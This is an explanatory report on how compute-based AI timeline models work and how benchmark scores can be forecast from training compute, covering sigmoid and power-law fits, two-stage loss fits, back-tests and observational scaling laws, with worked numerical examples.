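# Predicting benchmark scores from training compute to test AI timeline models

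## What do compute-based timeline models predict, and why is a benchmark score not among their outputs?

An AI timeline model is a quantitative forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. The milestone might be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, or transformative AI (TAI), which means AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One influential family of models treats computing power as the main driver of progress. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a system that reaches the milestone, projects how much computation AI developers will have each year, and forecasts that AI will reach the milestone in the year when the projection meets the requirement.

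The resulting dates lie years or decades ahead, so little can be checked in the meantime. Benchmark scores are available sooner, because developers publish them with each new release. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the share that an AI model gets right. The main compute-based models don't forecast these scores. Anyone who wants to use a score as evidence for an early or late AGI date in these models has to add a compute-to-score mapping, which is a rule that gives a distribution of scores for a stated amount of compute.

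### Compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. An NVIDIA H100, a chip built for AI work, runs at around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, according to *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), which presents Epoch AI's economic model of AI. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. One H100 would need a little over three years to do that much arithmetic.

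Forecasters express such numbers as powers of ten. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, or one unit on a log₁₀ scale. Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's guide to one of the timeline models. That is 25 times as much as GPT-3, or 1.4 OOMs more.

Raw counts leave out better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute puts them back in: it is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, the number of operations with some earlier year's algorithms that one operation is now worth. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes it as a product of three terms:

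effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Suppose a developer in 2025 spends $100 million on a training run and gets 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, so the run uses 10²⁵ FLOP. If one FLOP with 2025 software achieves as much as ten with 2020 software (Davidson's illustration), the run amounts to 10²⁶ effective FLOP in 2020 terms. If spending then doubles, chips deliver 1.5 times as many FLOP per dollar, and software becomes three times as efficient, the next run has nine times the effective compute, a gain of 0.95 orders of magnitude.

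Researchers estimate software efficiency by measuring how the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time. One study of image classifiers, quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that the best network of 2019 needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a 2012 network, to match AlexNet's accuracy. These models therefore use benchmark scores only to convert new FLOP into equivalent old FLOP. The conversion rate also depends on the benchmark. Astral Codex Ten reports that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differs by about a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. *GATE* adds that a given technique may save more compute in a large model than in a small one, and that some techniques reduce the compute needed for existing abilities without adding new ones. Two models with equal effective compute may therefore differ in how well they perform any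 given task.

### What the models take in and what they give out

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set the pattern for these models. Its central input is a probability distribution over the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Nobody could measure that, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. Cotra considered several defensible answers and gave each a weight.

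| Biological anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
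| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All neural computation since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that every anchor is far too low. For the neural network anchors, Cotra multiplied three quantities: the FLOP the system uses to process one second's worth of human experience (about 10¹⁶), the length of experience needed to tell whether a change to the system helped, and the number of such stretches that training requires, which grows with the number of parameters. Cotra was most uncertain about the length of experience needed, which could be anything from a second to several years.

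The other half of the model forecasts how much compute developers can afford. According to Epoch AI, Cotra projected that software efficiency would double every two to three years, the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a cap of 1% of the largest economy's output. Combining the two halves gives a probability of about 8% that developers can afford the required compute before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

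Davidson kept the same distribution of requirements and also modelled the progress towards meeting them. His best guess was that AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, would need 4 OOMs less effective compute than AI that could automate all of them, though he found anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. At half an OOM a year, closing that gap would take eight years. Partly automated research speeds up the growth of compute and software, so the median in the full simulation is three years. The simulation outputs yearly paths for software, hardware, spending, effective compute in the largest training run and GDP, as well as the date of full automation, which has a median of 2043. Davidson says the framework can forecast when AI could add $10 trillion a year to world output, but not when AI will be better than people at persuasion. It cannot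 forecast an exam score either, because nothing in the simulation represents a particular skill.

*GATE* comes closer to what a benchmark test would require, because it has an explicit curve from compute to performance. Let C be effective compute, T the amount that full automation would take, g the gap in OOMs between the start of automation and its completion, and f₀ the share of tasks that AI can already do. Between the start and the end of the gap,

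f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + g) / g

With f₀ = 5%, T = 10³⁴ and g = 4, a system with 10³² effective FLOP is halfway across the gap and can automate 52.5% of tasks. But f is a share of all labour tasks in the economy, which no test measures. The designers set f₀ indirectly, from the share of world output spent on computing. They suggest that outsiders might check the model against data on wages, prices and interest rates, but the current version does not produce these either.

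Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, was an early attempt to link compute to a system's observable behavior. The research group Convergence Analysis describes it step by step. A scaling law, a formula fitted to several hundred language models, gives the pre-training loss for a given amount of compute. Loss is the average error in predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The lower the loss, the more text a judge has to read to be 90% sure that a machine wrote it, and halving the distance to the lowest possible loss roughly doubles the amount of text. If a judge would need more text than a whole scientific paper contains, the system counts, under this approach, as able to do the scientist's work. The compute needed to reach that point is an upper bound on the compute needed for transformative AI, and projections of spending, chips and algorithms turn the bound into a date.

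The amount of text a judge needs to tell a model from a human scientist is a behavioural measure, and in principle one could test it on an existing model. But two steps in the argument are weak. A model that can write like a scientist may not be able to do science, and human judges need more text than the ideal judge in the mathematics, by a factor that Epoch AI left as a free parameter. Convergence Analysis varied that factor and the length of text required within ranges it considered reasonable, and the median predicted date moved later by decades.

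Later models still predict a date. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives its main output in its title.

### Joining a compute forecast to a score

Benchmark scores stop at 100%, while compute can keep growing by orders of magnitude, so a straight line between the two soon gives impossible scores. The usual remedy is to convert the score to a logit, which has no upper or lower limit. The logit of a score p, written as a number between 0 and 1, is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and about 4.6 at 99%. A straight line in logits becomes an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve when converted back to percentages. For example, if a benchmark's logit rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute and the score is 50% at 10²⁶ FLOP, the curve gives 27% at 10²⁵, 73% at 10²⁷ and 88% at 10²⁸.

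A curve of this kind gives a central estimate, but weighing evidence requires probabilities. The likelihood of a hypothesis given an observation is the probability of that observation if the hypothesis were true. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood of one hypothesis divided by that of another. A likelihood ratio of 3 for short to long timelines triples the odds of short timelines, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

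For a benchmark score s at date t, and a timeline hypothesis H, the likelihood is

P(s at t | H) = Σ P(s | c) × P(c at t | H), summed over the possible amounts of compute c

The likelihood of a score under a timeline hypothesis H is the average of its chances at each level of compute, weighted by the probability of that level under H at the given date. Suppose that under a short-timelines hypothesis, the leading model of a certain year is equally likely to have been trained with 10²⁷ or 10²⁸ FLOP, and that the chance of a score above 80% is 0.2 at the lower level and 0.6 at the higher. The likelihood of such a score is then 0.4. Under a long-timelines hypothesis with a probability of 0.9 for the lower level and 0.1 for the higher, it is 0.24, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.7 in favor of short timelines.

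The timeline model forecasts training compute over time, P(c at t | H), but not the benchmark score that a given amount of compute produces, P(s | c). Testing the model against a dated benchmark result requires P(s | c) too.

Anyone can check the compute forecast without a benchmark, and it has sometimes been badly off. Astral Codex Ten cites a 2025 comparison by John Crox, which found that Cotra and Davidson had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, while the measured rate was 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from software, which improved about threefold a year rather than the 30% they had assumed. Over five years, the two rates differ by 2.4 OOMs, which on the sigmoid above raises a score of 50% to about 91%. Someone who relied on the original compute forecasts would therefore have been surprised by a high score, even if their mapping from compute to score was perfect.

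The formula also assumes that, once compute is known, the timeline hypothesis adds no information about the score. Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors, for example, share almost the same forecast of how much compute developers can afford in the next few years, but differ by 13 OOMs in how much a transformative model needs. The formula gives nearly the same distribution of scores under both, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however impressive the result. A score can separate them only if one also argues that, at equal compute, systems would do better on the test in a world where TAI takes little compute to train than in a world where it takes a lot. The mapping then becomes P(s | c, H), which is harder to defend with data.

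*GATE* has an optional module that does make this kind of update. It starts with probabilities over several automation curves, compares each curve with the share of tasks automated so far, and discards those that disagree. The simulation's observations are exact, so each curve has a likelihood of either 1 or 0. Real benchmark results are much noisier, and most will change the probabilities without ruling anything out.

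Forecasters can estimate P(s | c) in a few ways. They can fit a sigmoid to the scores and compute of released models, or combine many benchmarks into one capability index and relate that to compute. They can also convert effective compute into the length of task that AI completes reliably, as the AI Futures Model does.

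## How is a curve of score against log compute fitted, and how far ahead does it predict?

Forecasters fit a sigmoid curve to models whose training compute and benchmark scores are both known, then use it to predict the score at a larger amount of compute. They back-test this method by fitting the curve to weaker models and comparing its predictions with the scores of stronger ones. In back-tests that extend up to about ten times past the fitted compute, the average error has been about two percentage points for models that share one training recipe and about six for models from many developers. Errors grow as the predictions extend further, and they can be very large when the weaker models score close to zero.

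### Fitting the score directly

The direct fit treats the logit of the score as a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

logit(s) = a + b × log₁₀ C

Here s is the score, C is training compute, b is the rise in the logit for each tenfold increase in compute, and a sets the height of the line. The forecaster chooses the a and b that bring the curve closest to the known scores.

Suppose one model scores 30% with 10²⁴ FLOP and another scores 50% with 10²⁵. The logit of 30% is −0.85 and the logit of 50% is 0, so b is 0.85. The curve then predicts a score of 70% at 10²⁶ FLOP (a logit of 0.85) and 84.5% at 10²⁷ (a logit of 1.69).

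This calculation assumes that scores can run all the way from 0% to 100%, and on many tests they can't. Someone who guesses on a four-option multiple-choice test gets about 25%. At the other end, a test with ambiguous questions or mistakes in its answer key may stop even a perfect model short of 100%. The forecaster can allow for this with a floor F and a ceiling U:

s = F + (U − F) / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

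This means rescaling each score to its position between the floor and the ceiling, (s − F)/(U − F), and then taking the logit as before. With a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 70%, the scores of 30% and 50% sit 43% and 71% of the way up. Their logits are −0.29 and 0.92, so b is now 1.20. The curve is steeper but levels off at a lower score. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, the same two scores sit only 7% and 33% of the way up, so most of the range is still above them.

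| Floor | Ceiling | Score at 10²⁶ FLOP | Score at 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 70% | 84.5% |
| 0% | 70% | 62.5% | 67.6% |
| 25% | 100% | 83.3% | 97.1% |

All three curves pass through both known scores, so the scores alone give no reason to prefer one, but the forecasts differ by 21 points one order of magnitude of compute ahead and by almost 30 points two orders ahead. The floor can be estimated roughly from the test's format, but the ceiling is harder to estimate because that requires scores from models that have nearly reached it.

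Scores near zero can also distort the fit. The logit changes very fast there, so a difference of one or two lucky answers between small models can set the slope of the whole curve. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting errors by fitting a plain sigmoid to the smallest models in each family and forecasting the score of the largest. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, a fit to the two smallest models predicted almost 100% for the model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 12%.

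They made the test easier by showing each model part of a worked solution, and varied how much they revealed until even small models began to score. They then fitted one curve to model size and amount of help together, and used its value at zero help as the prediction. Across three hard benchmarks, this cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The method requires a worked solution for every question and a family of related models to run, so forecasters who have only published scores cannot use it. A direct fit is trustworthy only once several models score clearly above the floor, and it is of little use for predicting emergent abilities, which seem absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones.

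### Going through the loss

Many developers fit the loss to compute, fit the score to the loss, and combine the two curves, rather than fitting scores to compute directly. This two-stage fit is attractive because loss is much steadier than accuracy. Loss is an average over a very large number of tokens, each contributing a continuous amount that depends on the probability the model gave it. A benchmark records only whether each answer was right. On a test of 200 questions, a model whose true success rate is 50% will often score anywhere from 43% to 57% by chance. The probability a model gives the right answer can also rise from 1% to 20% while a wrong answer remains more likely, which lowers the loss but leaves the score unchanged.

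The best-known demonstration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, none with more than a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted their loss with the formula

L(C) = a × Cᵇ + c

where b is negative and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss landed on the curve. OpenAI measured this loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data, and said it chose loss because it tends to be less noisy than other measures.

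OpenAI also forecast a score, GPT-4's pass rate on a set of Python programming problems called HumanEval, from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. GPT-4's pass rate was very close to the forecast for the group that OpenAI plotted and almost as close for the others, except the easiest, where it did worse than predicted. Three orders of magnitude is a long way to forecast a score, but OpenAI fitted only problems that the small models could solve at least occasionally, which removed the near-zero scores that ruined the Qwen forecast.

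Both loss and benchmark score have been forecast for Delphi, a family of language models from the open-source Marin project. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the project registered a forecast of the loss of its largest run, which used 10²³ FLOP, and came within 0.2% of the true value using 300 times less compute. van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid directly to the family's scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The largest model scored 25.9%. A fit to runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOP was 13 points too low, and including runs of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

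Loss still needs a careful fit. *Meta Models* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of training runs, compares several loss forecasts for Delphi's seven largest runs. The Marin team's own forecast missed by 0.018 nats (the usual unit of loss) on average, while a plain version of the standard scaling law, fitted to the smaller runs, missed by 0.149.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used a two-stage fit to forecast the benchmark results of its largest Llama 3 model before training it. Meta first trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters with compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and found the best model size for each budget. It then fitted a straight line to predict the negative log-likelihood of the correct benchmark answer from training compute. This loss is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Finally, Meta fitted a sigmoid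 to predict accuracy from this loss.

The largest model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3.6 orders of magnitude beyond the fitted runs. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low. To fit the curve from loss to accuracy, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small test runs. This gave it points on the upper part of the curve, which an outside forecaster may lack. The example also covers only one multiple-choice benchmark. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a shorter extrapolation with a similar method, in which a run with eight times the compute of the largest fitted run landed on the predicted curves for both answer loss and benchmark score.

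The step from loss to accuracy is the least reliable part of the prediction. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance depends on pre-training loss. They found a close fit to a straight line, after the usual transformations, in only 39% of cases, and small changes in the experimental setup could change the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that pre-training loss does correspond to capability as long as the pre-training data stays the same, even if the model's size, architecture or tokenizer changes. A developer can keep the data the same in its own experiments, but a forecaster comparing models from two companies that trained on different text can't rely on this correspondence.

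### Back-tests on released models

Outside forecasters can use only the models that developers release. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (David Owen, 2023) is the fullest test of the sigmoid fit on such models. It covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute.

Epoch AI used scaled compute instead of raw FLOP because some developers had balanced model size against training data better than others. A model's scaled compute is the compute that would reach the same loss if size and data were in the best proportion. Epoch AI calculated it by first estimating each model's loss from its size and the amount of data, using a scaling law. For example, if a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that is too large for its data, and a well-proportioned model could reach the same loss with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the scaled compute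 is 5 × 10²³ FLOP. This is technically a two-stage fit, but the loss is estimated from a formula rather than measured, and it serves only to put all the models on one compute axis.

Epoch AI then fitted sigmoids to scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks. For each back-test, it hid the models with the most scaled compute, fitted the curve to the others, and compared the forecast with the hidden scores. The mean absolute error was 6 percentage points one order of magnitude ahead and increased gradually with distance. The BIG-Bench curve reached human-level performance at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute. Epoch AI added that such forecasts need data from models that have already made some progress, because a steep rise is hard to predict from weak models alone.

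Individual tasks within BIG-Bench were less predictable than the whole. The error was under 10% for over half of them, and the forecasts clearly beat both chance and a simple baseline that used each task's average score. But a minority of tasks had very large errors, and tasks scored by multiple choice were especially prone to them. Averaging probably explains much of the difference between single tasks and the whole, since tasks whose scores rise early partly offset those whose scores rise late. Forecast errors are therefore likely to be larger on a narrow test of one skill than on a broad test like MMLU, even when both have the same number of questions.

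Scaled compute corrects for badly proportioned models but not for better data, better training methods or anything that happens after pre-training, and later releases differ a great deal in all of these. In another Epoch AI analysis, *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) plotted newer models on two harder benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP scored around chance, and some scored below it because they failed to understand the question format. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, it rose by about 17 points, with much more scatter.

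These slopes work for rough estimates, but for longer extrapolations it is safer to convert them to a sigmoid. A sigmoid is steepest halfway between its floor F and its ceiling U, where it rises by b × (U − F)/4 per order of magnitude of compute. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so its floor is about 25%, and a slope of 12 points corresponds to a b of 0.64. MATH Level 5 has no such floor, and its slope of 17 points corresponds to a b of 0.68. If Denain's slopes describe the middle of each curve, compute matters about equally for the two benchmarks, and most of the difference between 12 and 17 points comes from GPQA's guessing floor.

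Denain also found that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 scored higher than older models that used the same amount of compute. So a line fitted to released models mixes the effect of more compute with that of a later release date. The sample also omitted many of the strongest models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

### Fits under a single training recipe

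To isolate the effect of compute, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained all their own models at Apple for *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens of text. Every model in the main set had the same type of architecture and the same mixture of data (75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics). For the basic fit, they also fixed the ratio of training tokens to parameters at 20, close to the best value, so that only compute varied. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, mathematics and programming.

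Instead of a logit line, they used a power law for the logarithm of accuracy:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, and A and α are positive constants that differ from benchmark to benchmark. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and Q rises towards 1, again along an S-shaped curve. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast used nearly the same formula. The choice of curve affects the forecast. If both curves pass through 30% at 10²⁴ FLOP and 50% at 10²⁵, the power law predicts 67% at 10²⁶ and 79% at 10²⁷, while the sigmoid predicts 70% and 84.5%.

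For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues rescaled accuracy to start from a floor, which they measured by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. On ARC Easy, another set of school science questions, the floor was 29%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

They then fitted the law to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, leaving out any run that scored less than five points above chance, and forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The mean absolute error over the twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. On LBPP, a hard programming test, the forecasts were off by only 1.5 points, but scores were so low that this was 13% of the actual score.

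The highest attainable accuracy, or ceiling, is hard to estimate from the same models. Krajewski and colleagues refitted the law with the ceiling as an additional unknown. The fitted ceiling stayed at 100% for seven benchmarks and came out lower for the other five. The table gives those five, with SciQ for comparison. Errors are in percentage points. The smallest differences mean little because the researchers also changed the fitting routine.

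| Benchmark | What it tests | Error with ceiling at 100% | Fitted ceiling | Error with fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 1.5 | 90% | 0.2 |
| HellaSwag | How an everyday scene continues | 3.0 | 91% | 0.8 |
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 2.6 | 95% | 1.7 |
| Winogrande | What a pronoun refers to | 1.2 | 78% | 1.2 |
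| WebQS | Factual questions | 1.7 | 51% | 0.3 |

Krajewski and colleagues considered the ceilings for PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA meaningful, but thought those for Winogrande and WebQS unlikely to be correct, because no model in the fit had scored near the top of either test. Yet the implausible 51% ceiling on WebQS made the short-range forecasts much better, because the curve was flattening for some reason and a low ceiling fits any flattening well for a while. A good back-test over less than one order of magnitude of compute therefore can't show that a ceiling is real, and a wrong ceiling would distort forecasts two or three orders of magnitude further on.

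They also compared their direct fit with the two-stage method on the same runs. Across benchmarks, the direct power law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-stage fit had errors of 4.4 and 4.7, even though both had matched the smaller runs closely. They attribute the gap to small errors in the forecast loss, which become larger errors in accuracy when the curve from loss to accuracy is steep. This is hard to reconcile with Llama 3's successful forecast over a much longer distance. One plausible explanation is that Meta added Llama 2 models to the upper part of its curve, whereas the Apple fits used only runs below the cut-off, so both of their stages had to extrapolate.

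Other controlled tests give errors of a similar size. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B and forecast its scores at 1.4 million steps, 18 times further on. A sigmoid in log compute missed by 5.5 points on average over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, and a fit through the loss missed by 5.9. The sigmoid was almost exactly right on OpenBookQA and 13 points off on CommonsenseQA. Patel and colleagues cut the average error to 2.4 points by measuring how closely the model's word-by-word predictions followed an expert's solution. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an average error of 3.56% for logistic curves over 66 tasks, against 1.99% for a neural network trained on the histories of other models. Some of those tasks stopped improving with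 scale or got worse, which no rising sigmoid can reproduce.

These experiments are good evidence that scores change smoothly and predictably with compute when everything else stays the same. Krajewski and colleagues tested that condition by replacing their training mixture with C4, a collection of ordinary web text. Eight of the benchmarks still followed the power law, but on mathematics and programming the C4 models performed at chance with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP of training compute. Two developers could therefore use the same compute and end up at opposite ends of the GSM8K curve because they trained on different text. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) argues more generally that a law relating compute to benchmark performance is specific to one training setup.

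The Apple experiments also stop at the end of pre-training, so they leave out the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that developers now do before releasing a model. They cover only one type of architecture. Their largest run took about 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than half of what GPT-3 used in 2020. Nobody outside the leading companies can run the same experiment at 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the scale of the models whose scores matter for timelines.

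For a new model from a leading developer, the two-point error is a lower bound. Epoch AI's six-point error for forecasts one order of magnitude of compute ahead is a better starting figure, because it includes some of the variation between developers. That figure is an average, and a likelihood ratio also depends on how widely the errors are spread. If errors followed a bell curve, a mean absolute error of 6 points would imply a standard deviation of about 7.5, and a miss of 20 points would occur less than once in a hundred forecasts. The fat tail in Epoch AI's errors suggests that misses of that size are much more common on a single narrow benchmark.

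## Why do models trained with equal compute score differently, and can one scale cover them all?

Two models trained with the same compute can score 30 or 40 percentage points apart on the same test because their developers used different data, architectures and ratios of data to model size. A single curve of score against compute therefore fits models from different developers badly. Researchers instead estimate each model's ability from its results on many benchmarks and treat compute as one influence on that ability. A single scale of this kind covers most general-purpose language models fairly well, but it can only place models that have already been tested. A forecaster also has to guess how efficiently future developers will turn compute into ability.

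### Equal compute, unequal scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collects benchmark scores for 77 open base models (pre-trained but not instruction-tuned). Where developers published enough detail, it estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For Meta's Llama 2 7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The table shows three pairs of models from this data with nearly equal compute. MMLU tests general knowledge, HumanEval tests programming, and XWinograd consists of pronoun puzzles in several languages.

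| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HumanEval | XWinograd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10²² | 57.9% | 49.4% | 52.7% |
| Pythia 12B | 2.2 × 10²² | 25.6% | 11.6% | 68.2% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 3.4 × 10²³ | 69.4% | 39.6% | 77.8% |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | 30.9% | 12.2% | 73.6% |
| Code Llama 34B | 5.1 × 10²³ | 55.0% | 47.6% | 78.6% |
| LLaMA 65B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 63.9% | 23.2% | 77.7% |

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters but was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, compared with almost 290 for Qwen1.5 14B. Scaled compute, which adjusts for a poor balance between parameters and training tokens, would correct for part of that difference. It would help less with Phi-2, whose developers trained it on synthetic text generated by other models. Phi-2's total excludes the compute used to generate that text, so the model looks more efficient than it was.

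The Code Llama pair is harder to correct. Meta trained Code Llama on a large amount of extra code, and it scores twice as high as LLaMA 65B on programming (HumanEval) but nine points lower on general knowledge (MMLU). Crediting it with more compute would improve the fit on HumanEval and worsen it on MMLU. A correction that works for every benchmark has to allow for more than one kind of ability.

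The fit is also poor in larger samples. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted logistic curves to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the hardest BIG-Bench tasks. The curves predicted score from parameter count, a rough stand-in for compute. The share of the variation in scores that they accounted for (R²) ranged from 0.12 on a logic puzzle to 0.52 on a task about humor.

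### Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues proposed that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but that ability determines scores in the same way for every family. A family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Ruan and colleagues call their fits observational scaling laws because they used existing models instead of training new ones.

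They started from a table of 77 models in 21 families, with scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual skill. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the table can be compressed. Principal component analysis is a standard way to do this. It finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most, then the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on. Each weighted sum is a component, and each model gets one number per component.

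The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the table, and the first three together about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret the three as general ability, reasoning (mainly mathematics and code) and programming.

Within a family, each component S is close to a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

S = θ × log₁₀ C + ν

Each family has its own slope θ and height ν. For general ability, R² was above 0.9 in the families they examined, and the relationship was generally weaker for the other two components. To predict the score s on a new benchmark, they then fitted

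logit(s) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

The weights β and the constant α depend on the new benchmark but not on the family, so models from every family help estimate them. For a single family, the two formulas combine into the usual sigmoid of score against log compute.

The second formula does not contain compute. Ruan and colleagues can therefore include GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not published, as long as they know its scores on the standard tests. To make the results easier to read, they convert ability back into FLOP by asking how much compute a chosen reference family would need to match the model. The answer is the model's equivalent compute. If P is the right-hand side of the second formula, and the reference family follows the line P = w × log₁₀ C + b, then

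log₁₀(equivalent compute) = (P − b) / w

They chose Llama 2 as the reference.

### A worked conversion

Suppose there are only two standard benchmarks, one for knowledge and one for coding, and the main component is 0.6 × knowledge + 0.8 × coding. The reference family has two models, and another developer releases a new model.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Knowledge | Coding | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
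| Reference, small | 10²³ | 40% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Reference, large | 10²⁴ | 60% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Newcomer | 3.2 × 10²³ | 50% | 50% | 0.70 |

In the reference family, ability rises by 0.20 for each tenfold increase in compute. The new model's ability of 0.70 is 0.10 above the large model's, which corresponds to half an order of magnitude more compute. Its equivalent compute is therefore 10²⁴·⁵, or 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times what its developer used.

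Suppose a fit across many models on a third benchmark gives logit(s) = 10 × ability − 6. The new model's logit is then 1, so its predicted score is 73%. Using the new model's actual compute and the reference family's curve would have given a logit of −1, or 27%.

Equivalent compute also depends on the task. If the third benchmark required only coding, the newcomer's 50% would correspond to 100 times the compute of the large reference model, which scored 30%, so its equivalent compute would be 10²⁶ FLOP. If the benchmark required only knowledge, its equivalent compute would be 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the amount the developer used. Ruan and colleagues therefore recalculate equivalent compute for each benchmark they want to predict.

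The reference family has only three models, trained with 8.4 × 10²² to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Estimates of equivalent compute outside that range rely on extending a line through three points, so for recent leading models they are best read as a rough ranking.

### How well ability predicts new scores

For most tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the other 30. These predictions were generally closer than those from raw compute, including on several tasks where ability had seemed to appear abruptly. Raw compute gave reasonably good predictions only for the average score across all BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

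Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well models work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps. They held out the top 10% of models on each of two agent benchmarks: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The formula predicted the held-out scores accurately, even though the remaining models were more than 10% behind. When they held out the top 20% on AgentBench instead, the formula underestimated the strongest models somewhat. Programming was important on both benchmarks. In the AgentBench formula, a rise of ten percentage points on HumanEval adds 0.26 to the logit, more than the same rise on any other test.

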